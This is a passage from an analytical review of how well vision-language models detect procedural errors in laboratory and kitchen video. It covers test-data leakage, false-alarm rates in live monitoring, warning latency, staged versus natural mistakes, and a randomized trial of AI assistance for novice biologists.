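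Cong and colleagues also report that LabOS-VLM outperformed its own base model at every size. This is better evidence that the training had an effect, because it rules out differences between model families. But the improvement could come from learning the expected format and the usual answer rather than from better perception.

### What the model may have seen before

There are three descriptions of the data, and they don't match.

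| | Main paper | Supplement | Public 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | FineBio, JoVE and LSV | FineBio and JoVE | FineBio and JoVE |
| Test data | A held-out subset, with results presented as LSV | 2,000 in-house clips | LSV |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Vision encoder | Not stated | Trained | Left unchanged |

If the training data did not include LSV, the test was fairly strong. Japanese researchers filmed *FineBio* at black tables in two locations, so a recording from Stanford would show new people in a new laboratory.

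If LSV videos were in both the training and test data, the test could have been much easier. LSV includes four recordings of one procedure, one correct and three with different errors, made within six minutes. It also includes some procedures filmed by two cameras at once, according to YinkaiW. A model trained on one recording and tested on a near-duplicate could have recognised the scene or even the staged error. The supplement describes LSV as split by scene and operator, which would prevent some of this overlap, but it isn't clear whether Cong and colleagues used that split for LabOS-VLM. Even with that split, different scenes can show the same laboratory, pipettes and racks.

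A tenth of LSV is about 24 videos, which would contain three or four of its 36 listed issues if the issues were evenly spread. The 2,000 test clips probably included other footage, though the size of the test doesn't prove this. If the clips were each ten seconds long and didn't overlap, they would total 5.6 hours, or 14 minutes for each of the 24 videos, which is longer than a typical LSV session.

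FineBio could cause a similar problem if the test included its clips, because its developers filmed every trial with six cameras. If Cong and colleagues assigned each clip to training at random with a probability of 80%, there would be a more than 99.9% chance that the training data included another view of the moment shown in a given test clip. FineBio's own split avoids this by putting different participants in each set, with 22 in training, 5 in validation and 5 in the test. Cong and colleagues report an 80/10/10 split, so they must have divided the videos differently.

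FineBio also contains very few mistakes. When participants made an unrecoverable mistake or did steps in the wrong order, the developers filmed the trial again. They later found serious procedural errors in only four of about 230 trials and minor ones in six. JoVE's teaching videos almost always show correct work too.

The supplement describes the FineBio clips as having error labels, but FineBio's own annotations don't include any. Cong and colleagues may have labelled small slips themselves, or created "violations" by pairing correct footage with the wrong protocol step. The second method would teach a model to detect the wrong step but not a badly performed one. It might flag a worker who adds enzyme too early but miss one who adds it at the right time with a used pipette tip.

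### The public 7B version

The publicly available version is a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, published by cong-lab. A different model scored over 90%, and the adapter's settings differ from those in the supplement. The adapter's training changed only the language model, so it can change how the model uses visual information but not what the vision encoder extracts.

Training went through the examples twice, but the best checkpoint came after the first pass. More repetition of the same footage apparently didn't help.

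According to the model card, performance may drop with other kinds of input or prompts. The card recommends prompts like those used in training, which supply the protocol and the steps done so far in a structured format. If rewording a question lowered the score on the same clip, the drop would measure how much the model's skill depended on familiar wording, since the video would be unchanged. The card also restricts the model to research and states that laboratory work still requires human review.

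Researchers could learn a lot by running the adapter and the untuned Qwen2.5-VL on LSV's pipette clips, with both the recommended prompt and a plain one.

### Learning from simulated robot failures

*LabRobFail* uses a simulated chemistry laboratory in which robots are made to fail in 11 ways, such as dropping a beaker, skipping a step or stopping before reaching a button. It contains more than 20,000 recordings, including pairs that show one success and one failure under identical conditions. Its developers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to detect failures, locate them in time and suggest corrections.

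The open-weight models described earlier were close to guessing at detection, and GPT-5.4, from 2026, did no better, scoring 52.3%. GPT-5.4 was the best of seven general models at locating the failure, but scored only 15.9%. The table compares the trained model with the version of Qwen3-VL-8B it started from.

| Test setting | Detection, untrained | Detection, trained | Locating, untrained | Locating, trained |
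|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects and scenes | 59.5% | 90.8% | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| New scenes | 68.3% | 85.6% | 4.4% | 74.4% |
| New objects | 64.9% | 79.2% | 5.3% | 60.2% |
| New objects and scenes | 62.8% | 71.0% | 4.8% | 41.4% |

Training added 31 points to detection in familiar settings but only 8 when both the objects and the scenes were new. The gain in locating failures shrank proportionally less, from 72 points to 37. The trained model thus seems to have learned something general about when failures occur, but also a lot that is specific to the objects and scenes in its training videos.

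The familiar test is especially easy because the developers split those recordings at random, so close variants of a training example can appear in it. Even the new settings come from the same simulator, and the same software produced their failures. The model also received frames chosen at transitions between actions, each with its time step printed in the corner. Real bench video has no such markers, and removing the printed numbers lowered the locating score by 6.6 points.

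One experiment helps show whether the vision encoder is the bottleneck. When the developers trained the language model but left the encoder and its connection to the language model unchanged, the locating score in familiar settings was 60.2%. This was 17 points below the full method but nearly 55 points above the untrained model, so about three-quarters of the gain required no change to the encoder or the connection. The encoder's output must already have contained much of the useful information, although some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format and when failures usually happen.

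Tacit, the small encoder from *LabProc and Tacit*, also improved on most of the paper's benchmark tasks after training on laboratory video. But a model that gets better at recognizing physical states won't necessarily detect handling errors.

### Detectors tested on other people's recordings

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) provides the strongest counter-evidence. It contains 2,197 recordings of robot tasks from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. About three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. Each of 13 models had to decide whether the robot had completed its task.

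Gemini 3 Flash had the highest mean balanced accuracy, 0.77, followed by Gemma 4 31B with 0.75. Five models trained to detect robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63, below every general-purpose model except the smallest. To check whether model size explained these low scores, Navasardyan and colleagues also tested the model that each detector was built from.

| Trained detector | Its score | Score of its base model |
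|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

None of the detectors improved on its base model, though two of the differences are too small to matter. Guardian did much better on two sources released by its own developers. Without those sources, it scored 0.596, compared with 0.639 for its base model.

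A single accuracy figure, like the one for LabOS-VLM, can look respectable even when a model barely distinguishes success from failure. RoboFAC reported 80.6% accuracy on a test in which 79.7% of the recordings showed failures. On a balanced set of 60 recordings in FailBench, the same model labelled all 30 failures as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes. A model that behaved this way on the original test would score 81.1%, close to the published figure. LabOS-VLM may not have this problem, but its accuracy alone can't rule it out.

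FailBench doesn't include laboratory work, and all its robots have simple two-fingered grippers. LabRobFail tested its model on data from its own simulator, while FailBench mostly tested detectors on data from elsewhere, so their results are compatible. Together they suggest that training works well for a fixed set-up but that its benefits can shrink or vanish when the set-up changes. Training might therefore be enough for a laboratory with one bench and one camera, provided it tests the model again after moving either.

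Video of people provides similar evidence. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (2026) gave general models only a description of the task, such as making a quesadilla, with no training on it. They matched or outperformed some detectors trained on labelled examples.

Another option is to look up reference material when the model needs it. In *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026), a robot system for biology laboratories, a model given such material judged from still images whether a written condition was met before or after a step. It was right in 62 of 75 cases (83%), the best result among the models tested. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 90%, and the test didn't involve movement. But when a laboratory changes its protocol, changing a reference document is much easier than retraining a model.

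### Where more footage may not be enough

In FailBench, models did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved, but badly when the outcome depended on physical contact, such as whether a part was fully inserted. On the assembly recordings, the 13 models averaged 0.52 and the best scored 0.60. The five detectors trained on robot failures scored between 0.49 and 0.53, so neither general ability nor that training helped much.

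In an image, a fully seated part and an almost seated one can differ by only a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose the area of the image it needed to answer the question, then judge a crop of that area. This raised its overall score by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797, and its assembly score from 0.567 to 0.591, which is still close to chance.

A tip brushing the bench poses the same problem, and the contact is often briefer and the tip transparent. Training is more likely to help models detect tip reuse, because a tip change is slower and easier to see. The most useful new footage would show many workers in several laboratories doing the same task, both with and without changing tips. All footage from at least one laboratory would be kept out of training.

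## Detecting errors in live video

A model that receives a finished recording can use later frames to interpret earlier ones. If a worker stops, looks at the pipette and throws a tube away, those frames suggest that something went wrong just before. A model analyzing live video has to assess each movement without later frames, and its answer is most useful if it arrives before the worker's next action.

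### Short windows

LabOS has a typical setup for detecting errors in live video. According to Cong and colleagues, the glasses send video segments of 5 to 10 seconds to a server, which passes them to the model at 4 frames a second. Each segment, or window, therefore gives the model 20 to 40 frames. The model returns structured text, which the glasses turn into a message on the display or a sound.

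Short windows have some advantages. With frames a quarter of a second apart, a 0.3-second touch always appears in at least one. An alarm raised on a 6-second window also locates the error to within a few seconds, whereas the untrained models in *LabRobFail* could rarely find the moment of failure in a full recording.

However, the cuts fall at arbitrary moments. A tip change that takes 2 seconds has a one-in-three chance of crossing the boundary between two 6-second windows. One window then ends with the pipette over the waste container, and the next begins with a tip that might be new or old. Starting a new 6-second window every 4 seconds solves this, because any 2-second event then fits inside at least one window, but it adds 50% more windows to process.

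A model watching live video can't see what happens next, even if the clips it receives overlap. Suppose a worker has just dispensed DNA and moves a hand toward the primers with the used tip still on the pipette. The worker may be about to reuse the tip, or may be reaching past the primers for the waste container. A warning at this point could be false, but a warning after the tip touches the primers would be too late to keep them clean.

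Skipped steps are similarly hard to detect live. A model with the full recording can check whether a missing step happens later, but a live model has to identify the last moment at which the worker could still do it. In a PCR set-up, for example, a worker who hasn't added the enzyme can still do so until the tube goes into the machine.

Developers designed most video models to answer questions about finished recordings. *Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video* (2026) argues that this makes them a poor fit for live video, where the view is always partial and the user may not ask a question. *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Provide Live Step-by-Step Task Guidance?* (Bhattacharyya, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that live guidance requires models that can react at any time instead of taking turns. LabOS approximates this by calling its model every 5 to 10 seconds.

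### Keeping a record of earlier steps

Each window is so short that the system has to give the model a written record of earlier events. LSV's published example prompt contains the protocol, the current step and a list of earlier steps with two numbers for each, apparently times. It also contains an instruction to report an error only if the window or the record supports it, which should reduce false alarms.

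The example record has no entry for the pipette tip, so if a tip goes into the DNA in one window and into the primers three windows later, the model can't connect the two events. The record would need an entry such as "tip last used in DNA", which the model would have to update at every tip change.

*ProactEgoMem* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests this kind of memory in live egocentric video of daily life and scientific work. Its listed subjects include "tool lifecycle", so it may be the closest match to tip reuse among the new live tests. Its videos average 202 seconds, so two uses of a tip could be many windows apart.

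LSV has two tasks in the live format. In one, with 255 examples, the model gets the protocol, the record and a short window of video, and identifies the step shown. In the other, with 512 examples, it decides whether the procedure moves to a new step during the window. Neither task tests error detection, so a worker reusing a pipette tip would not change the correct answers.

A model could also do well on these tasks without perceiving much. If a step lasts 30 seconds and a window lasts 6, only about one window in five contains the start of a new step, so always answering "no change" would be right about 80% of the time. LSV's scoring program reports balanced accuracy, which would give this strategy 50%. In fast work, people might disagree about which step a window mainly shows. The 90-second PCR recording described earlier follows a 13-step protocol, or about 7 seconds a step if all the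 steps appear, so most 6-second windows would show parts of two steps.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published scores on either task, even though tracking steps window by window was a main purpose of cong-lab's 7B model.

The LSV examples supply the record, but in real use the model would have to write it. If a model updated the record correctly at 95% of steps, and its mistakes were independent, the record would be fully correct after 13 steps in only 51% of sessions. A wrong record can make correct work look like a deviation. For example, if the record still lists step 4 as the current step, a worker who correctly starts step 6 will appear to have skipped step 5.

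### Why most live alarms would be false

A live system makes many separate judgments, and nearly all of them concern correct work. A 30-minute session split into 6-second windows requires 300 judgments. If three windows each contain one error, a model with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity will catch 2.4 errors on average. It will also raise about 15 false alarms (297 × 0.05), so only about one alarm in seven will be right.

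The table shows how this changes with specificity if sensitivity stays at 80%.

| Correct windows passed | False alarms per session | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 7% |
| 95% | 15 | 14% |
| 99% | 3 | 45% |
| 99.7% | 1 | 73% |

A model that passes 90% of error-free windows would interrupt the worker needlessly once a minute. To raise no more than one false alarm per session, it has to pass about 99.7% of them.

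Published detectors have had similar trouble. Li and colleagues' survey of procedural assistants includes a 2025 detector that looks for unusual eye movements and could work live because it doesn't need the full video. On HoloAssist, a collection of videos of people handling objects and equipment, it caught 59% of errors, and 14% of its alarms were right. That is also about one in seven, although the test didn't use 6-second windows.

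Tests with many staged failures can hide the problem of false alarms. The statistical filter in *AEGIS*, the monitor for pipetting robots, had an average precision of 0.89 on recorded transfers, but random ranking would have scored about 0.78 because 36 of the 46 transfers were failures. The filter also flagged six of the ten normal transfers. At that rate, it would raise about 178 false alarms in a run of 300 transfers with three failures. Ten transfers are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even a 20% rate would mean about 59 false alarms.

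One remedy is to require alarms in two consecutive windows. If false alarms are independent, this reduces them from 15 per session to fewer than one. The model would still catch about 1.9 of the three errors if the evidence lasted long enough to appear in both windows. That could work for a fallen tip, but not for a 0.3-second touch. A bad camera angle can also cause false alarms in several windows in a row.

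Another option is to check less often. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes a system that tracks a worker's progress continuously but compares the expected and observed actions only when it has confirmed a step. A 13-step session then needs 13 checks instead of 300. With three faulty steps and the same sensitivity and specificity, the system would raise one false alarm every two sessions on average, and 83% of its alarms would be correct. However, each check would cover more than two minutes of work, which might make 95% specificity harder to maintain, and the warning would come only after the step was over.

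### Live mistakes in the kitchen

*Streaming Interventions* (Bhattacharyya, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ego-MC-Bench, a test of whether a model can correct a cook's mistakes as they happen. The researchers filmed people in real kitchens from complementary viewpoints to mark when each mistake became apparent. Experts supplied the instructions and corrections. A model has to recognise when the cook has completed an instruction, step in when they make a mistake, and say what is wrong.

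The benchmark scores timing and content separately. Precision and sensitivity measure whether the model intervenes when a real mistake occurs, and two text-similarity measures compare its wording with the expert's. The table gives the June 2026 timing results for single recipe steps and whole recipes. Dashes mark combinations without a published score.

| | Warnings that were right, single steps | Mistakes caught, single steps | Warnings that were right, whole recipes | Mistakes caught, whole recipes |
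|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 18% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12% | 17% | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10% | 34% | 4% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2% | 29% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained for the task | 39% | 14% | 30% | 8% |

Gemini 3 Flash missed four in five mistakes over whole recipes, and only one in 20 of its warnings was right. This is far worse than the hypothetical detector, which caught 80% of mistakes and was right in one of every seven warnings. Four open-weight models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, caught no mistakes even on separate steps.

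Most cooking videos contain few mistakes and no timed corrections, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues turned ordinary videos into artificial examples with both. After training on a collection that included these examples, Qwen3.5-2B gave far fewer warnings. The share that were right rose from 2% to 39%, but the model caught half as many mistakes. A version trained on different data gave even fewer warnings, of which 75% were right, and caught 5% of mistakes. Someone who dislikes interruptions might prefer the trained models, but neither could be the only check on a person's work.

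The content scores were also low. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.10 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. A correct warning can score low on this measure if its wording differs from the reference. For example, "you need a fresh tip" and "don't reuse that one" mean the same thing but share no words. A warning with the opposite meaning can also score high, since "change the tip" and "don't change the tip" differ by only one word.

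Model performance on kitchen videos is only a rough guide to performance in the laboratory. Perception is probably easier in the kitchen because spoons and pans are larger than pipette tips and many ingredients have distinctive colours. But cooks vary more in how they work, which makes it harder to decide what counts as a mistake.

### Knowing when to speak

In *GuideMe*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested live guidance on a wider range of activities. Their benchmark has 2,458 videos of cooking, object handling, daily tasks and fitness, with 473 reserved for testing. At each test moment, a model sees only the previous 60 seconds of video and the conversation so far. It must either answer "Silent" or give an instruction, a confirmation or a correction.

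The main results cover similar numbers of moments when the assistant should speak and moments when it should stay silent. The paper reports each outcome as a share of all tested moments, but the table shows these figures converted to shares of each kind of moment.

| | Spoke when it should | Stayed silent when it should | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 48% | 57% |
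| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% | 82% | 58% |

All four models performed close to chance at deciding when to speak. The first column counts any response, even a wrong one, so it is a lenient measure. Gemini 3 Pro missed 35% of the moments that called for a response. The paper gives this rate as 22%, but that figure is a share of all tested moments.

Liu and colleagues also combine timing and content in an overall score, where a model earns 100 for correctly staying silent and up to 100 for a response, depending on its quality. Dispider, an older model, gave almost no responses and scored 43.6, higher than the more capable GPT-5.2 (38.9) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (37.8). LSV's session rubric can also rank a model that reports nothing above more capable ones.

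The models responded to errors less well than they gave routine instructions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 33.0 on instructions and 20.2 on errors. In one video, a cook making a pizza in a mug reached for the sauce, and the reference answer was a reminder to use marinara instead of salsa. GPT-5.2 instead gave the next step, which was to add a tablespoon of pizza sauce. A model can produce that instruction from the recipe alone, but it has to look at the jar to correct the cook.

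Liu and colleagues normally gave each model a correct conversation history. On a sample of 100 videos, replacing it with the model's own earlier responses raised the share of needed interventions that GPT-5.2 missed from 30% to 75%, and the share that Gemini 3 Pro missed from 37% to 63%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to early mistakes that make the history less and less reliable. LSV's step-tracking tasks also supply a correct history, so they may overstate live performance.

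A longer video window helped slightly. Doubling it from 60 to 120 seconds raised Gemini 3 Pro's overall score from 44.8 to 47.6, and halving it to 30 seconds lowered the score to 40.3. The differences came mostly from false alarms, and the share of missed interventions barely changed. LabOS uses much shorter windows, so it depends more on its written record to avoid false alarms.

In a more realistic setup, the system prompted each model once a second to either speak or stay silent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro spoke unnecessarily at nearly half of the moments tested. For Gemini, that would be about 29 needless remarks a minute. Prompting Gemini every half second didn't improve its overall score, and prompting it every two seconds lowered the score.

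It isn't always clear when a model should point out a mistake. *GuideMe* places a correction at the end of the faulty action, while Ego-MC-Bench marks mistakes as soon as they become apparent. A model that warned a worker early could therefore do well on Ego-MC-Bench and badly on *GuideMe*. Neither includes scores for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. Better general video perception might help those models recognise mistakes sooner, but it wouldn't necessarily help them judge when to stay quiet.

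### How long a warning takes

A warning is useful after a mistake becomes visible and before it becomes irreversible. *DIVE* (October 2026), a benchmark, marks when mistakes become visible in egocentric videos and requires the model to intervene once there is enough evidence. *Mistake Attribution* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) marks when they become irreversible. The time between the two varies widely in laboratory work.

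| Mistake | First visible | Point of no return | What a late warning can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip reuse between DNA and primers | The used tip moves to the primers | The tip touches the primers | Keep the primers out of other reactions |
| Enzyme added to the wrong tube | The tip enters the wrong tube | The liquid leaves the tip | Prompt the worker to replace the tube |
| Mixing cut short | The worker stops mixing | The tube goes into the PCR machine | Nothing for that reaction |

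A hand moving at 30 cm a second covers the 20 cm between two racks in 0.7 seconds, so a system that waits for a 6-second window to end could almost never prevent the tip reuse in the first row. It might have several minutes to respond to the short mixing.

A warning that comes too late to stop a pipette tip from touching the primers can still be useful. A worker who learns a minute later that the primers are contaminated can throw them away before setting up another 20 reactions. Li and colleagues claim in their survey that detecting an error five seconds late has little practical value, which is true if the aim is to prevent the contact but too strict for other uses of a warning.

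When a model analyzes video in windows, the delay between an error and the warning is the wait for the window to end plus the time for transmission and processing. If an error is equally likely at any point in a 6-second window, the average wait is 3 seconds. If transmission and processing take another 2 seconds, the warning arrives 2 to 8 seconds after the error, or 5 on average. With 10-second windows, the average delay is 7 seconds and the maximum is 12. Cong and colleagues describe LabOS's feedback as real-time but give no measured delay.

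The server also has to process video as fast as it arrives. If it processes windows one at a time and takes 8 seconds for each 6-second window, it falls another 2 seconds behind with every window. By the end of a 30-minute session, its warnings would be about ten minutes late. Longer reasoning makes such delays more likely. *EgoPro-Bench* (2026), a test of live assistance with 2,400 egocentric videos, reports that training models to reason more briefly improved their interaction under real-time limits.

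Small models can already respond quickly. *LiveCC* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that provides live commentary on sport and other video. On an H100, a data-centre processor, it took an average of 0.16 seconds per frame to generate text and commented within a second. At that speed, it could keep up with LabOS's 4 frames a second, which would take 0.64 seconds to process. But on single steps in Ego-MC-Bench, it caught 43% of the mistakes and only 3% of its warnings were right. VideoLLM-online, an earlier live model that processes 10 to 15 frames a second on an older data-centre processor, spoke at every moment tested in *GuideMe*.

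Stopping a laboratory robot after an alarm can add to the delay. *AEGIS* took an average of 13.3 seconds to stop its pipetting robot in nine runs, because the robot could pause only at certain points in its program. A robot can pipette into several more wells in that time. A person can stop sooner, but must first notice the warning and decide to believe it.

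## How perception tests differ from trials with people

A perception test gives every model the same footage and scores only their answers. In a human trial, people do laboratory work with or without a model's help. The tasks, equipment and time are the same for everyone, and the trial scores the result of the experiment. That result depends partly on the model, but also on how skilled the people are, what they ask, and whether they notice, believe and act on the model's warnings and advice.

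The same work can pass a perception test and fail a trial's measure of results, or the reverse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which novices practised pipetting by diluting a yellow dye. A machine checked the volumes by measuring how much light each sample absorbed. If a tip brushed the bench on its way to the dye, a perception test would count an error, but the sample would probably still pass. If a worker with perfect technique used a badly calibrated pipette, the video would show no error, but the sample would fail.

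Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what an AI safety evaluation measured and which claims the measurement supports. For example, a model's ability to find errors added to published protocols is not direct evidence that it can help a user work out why an experiment failed. Finding errors in video is similarly indirect evidence that the person in the video would have done better with the model's help.

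### Filming and labelling a perception test

The first decision in designing a perception test is whom to film. Cong and colleagues had seven researchers record LSV's 242 videos, so the videos are not independent samples of how people work. If a collection has n videos, with m of each person, and scores for the same person's videos have a correlation of ρ, the average score is about as precise as one from n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) people filmed once each. LSV has about 35 videos per person, so with a correlation of 0.1 its average score would be about as precise as one from 55 people filmed once each. Researchers also handle a pipette differently from novices, who may grip it oddly, hesitate or restart a step, so a test of a coach for novices should include some videos of novices.

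Natural errors take a lot of filming to collect. If workers make a serious error in one session out of 20, a team has to film about 2,000 sessions to record 100 errors. Staging errors takes far less filming, and the team can also record a matching correct version with the same person, bench and materials.

In a demonstration of LabOS, Cong and colleagues ran correct and incorrect PCR set-ups, and only the correctly prepared reactions produced the expected bright band of DNA on a gel. A check like this can confirm that a staged error affected the result, but it can miss contamination, because primers contaminated by a reused tip might still give a bright band.

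At least two experts should label each clip independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. If each expert marks 10% of clips as errors, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If these experts agree on 90% of clips, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

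Wrong labels lower even a perfect model's score. Suppose a test has 200 clips, 30 of which show real errors, and the experts labeling them miss three errors and mark eight correct clips as errors. A model that judges every clip correctly would appear to catch 27 of 35 errors and pass 162 of 165 correct clips, so its balanced accuracy would be 88%.

People should take the test too, ideally both with the full video and with only the frames that the model receives. If experts catch 90% of errors in the full video but only 60% in those frames, and the model catches 55%, frame sampling accounts for more of the model's shortfall than poor perception does. Cong and colleagues don't report a score for people on LSV.

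The test footage also has to stay out of the models' training data. Keeping most clips private helps, as does filming new ones after a model's release. Keeping other videos of the same people out of training is difficult with LSV because it has only seven researchers, too few to set aside a tenth of them for testing.

### What staging distorts

Staged mistakes can differ from natural ones in where they happen, how they look and what follows. Loginova and Keller (2026), in *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, tried to reduce these differences with PIE-V, a system that adds believable mistakes to egocentric videos of everyday tasks. It plans a mistake, rewrites the list of steps so that later steps still make sense, and replaces part of the video with AI-generated footage. Loginova and Keller used it to add 102 mistakes and 27 corrections to 50 scenarios from 17 tasks.

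PIE-V has five types of mistake. The table gives a PCR example of each, along with the tendencies that Loginova and Keller draw from research on human error.

| Type | PCR example | When people tend to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Leaving out the enzyme | More often as the work goes on, especially near the end |
| Insertion | Adding the primers twice | Seldom, but more often in the middle |
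| Substitution | Spinning the tube instead of mixing it | Less often in the later stages |
| Transposition | Adding the enzyme before the water | Under time pressure or when tired |
| Wrong execution | Adding 10 µl instead of 1 µl | Early, while learning, and sometimes again near the end |

An actor told to make a mistake may ignore these tendencies and choose whichever step is easiest to film. PIE-V instead weights each step's chance of being chosen by (0.15 + 0.85 × load) × phase factor. The load depends on the step's length and complexity, and the phase factor depends on whether the step comes early, midway or late. Within the same phase, a step with a load of 0 is 15% as likely to be chosen as a step with a load of 1. These weights are informed guesses about where people go wrong, and nobody has fitted them to laboratory work.

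Careless staging can make a recording contradict itself. Loginova and Keller give the example of a list of steps that omits pouring water, although the video later shows a full coffee cup. The same problem would arise if an actor pretended to forget the 33 µl of water in a PCR recipe but the tube still ended up with the full 50 µl. A model that detected the full volume could reasonably give an answer that contradicts the label.

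A mistake can also be believable but too easy to see. An actor might hold a tip against the bench for a full second to make sure the camera records it. At one frame a second, that contact would always appear in a frame, but most natural touches would not. Loginova and Keller's form for human raters therefore has separate scores for how natural a mistake is and how easy it would be to miss.

Raters also decide whether a departure from the instructions is a real mistake or an acceptable variation, and whether it breaks the logic of the whole procedure. The second decision can be difficult, so each rater rates their confidence in it from 1 to 3. The score is the total confidence of those who answered "yes" divided by everyone's total. If two raters answer "yes" with a confidence of 3 and one answers "no" with a confidence of 2, the score is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. A laboratory test could keep such scores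 and report results separately for clear and doubtful errors.

People often notice a mistake and fix it, but an actor staging one may carry on, so the video contains no correction for the model to recognise. PIE-V adds corrections, but it uses generated footage, so a model might detect the artificial segment instead of the mistake. Putting generated segments in some correct videos as well would help to test for this.

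### From a visible error to a corrected one

Even a realistic perception test measures only some of the steps needed for a warning to help. The table tracks 100 errors through four steps, using invented percentages.

| Link | Share that passes | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The error is visible in the footage | 70% | 70 |
| The model detects it | 60% | 42 |
| The model gives the right advice | 80% | 34 |
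| The person follows the advice well | 80% | 27 |

The person corrects 27 of the 100 errors (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.27). Perfect detection would raise this to 45. Making every error visible, perhaps with a second camera, would raise it to 38, and perfect advice would raise it to 34. These figures leave out the effect of false alarms.

Percentages from successive steps can be multiplied only if each later one describes the errors that passed the previous step. Obvious errors may be easier both to detect and to fix, so it would be wrong to multiply 60% from a test with obvious errors by 80% from a trial with subtle ones.

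How much correcting 27% of errors raises the success rate of experiments depends on how many serious errors a person makes. If one uncorrected serious error ruins an experiment, and such errors occur independently at an average of λ per experiment, the success rate is e^(−λ). A novice who makes three serious errors on average succeeds 5% of the time. Correcting 27% of them reduces the average to 2.2 and raises the success rate to 11%. For someone who makes one serious error on average, the rate rises from 37% to 48%.

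In either case, a trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a standard two-sided test.

### The Active Site trial

The trial that Hong and colleagues describe ran from June to August 2025 and was the largest of its kind at the time. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks without human guidance or a supplied protocol. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

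The main measure was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a non-pathogenic virus. The rates for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
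| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row compares five people with four, so it is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the work was much harder than expected.

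The evidence of a benefit was clearest for cell culture. Among all participants, the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who met the attendance requirement, 80% of the model group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.025). A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

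The trial couldn't hold the models fixed. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. They could also switch between models whenever they liked, so the results describe access to a changing set of models rather than any single model.

The study supplied participants with laptops and smartphones, and they could upload images to the models. About 60% of the model group did so. That figure covers only OpenAI and Google models, because the exported Claude data didn't include files. The number of images people uploaded didn't predict whether they succeeded at cell culture.

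A model has much less opportunity to detect errors from photographs than from continuous video. With photographs, the participant has to suspect a problem, decide what to photograph and ask a useful question. Someone who reuses a pipette tip without realising it has no reason to send a picture. The upload figures are therefore weak evidence of what the models could have done if they had seen the bench throughout the session.

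Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey aseptic technique and the appearance of healthy cells better than text does. The researchers had expected cell culture to depend heavily on skills normally learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it. Novices can apparently learn some of these skills by watching videos, even without a model observing their work.

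### Wrong advice before the bench work began

In November 2026, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND published a new analysis of the model group's cloning attempts. Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose DNA fragments and a method for joining them. They did this entirely on a computer, so a model could help without seeing anything at the bench.

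The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. They checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used a wrong combination of fragments, and another four had chosen the right fragments but the wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

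The success rate for the hands-on part could thus be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) in the original count. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the higher figure is about 26% to 59%. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or skilled, so the others might have done worse at the bench even with the right materials.

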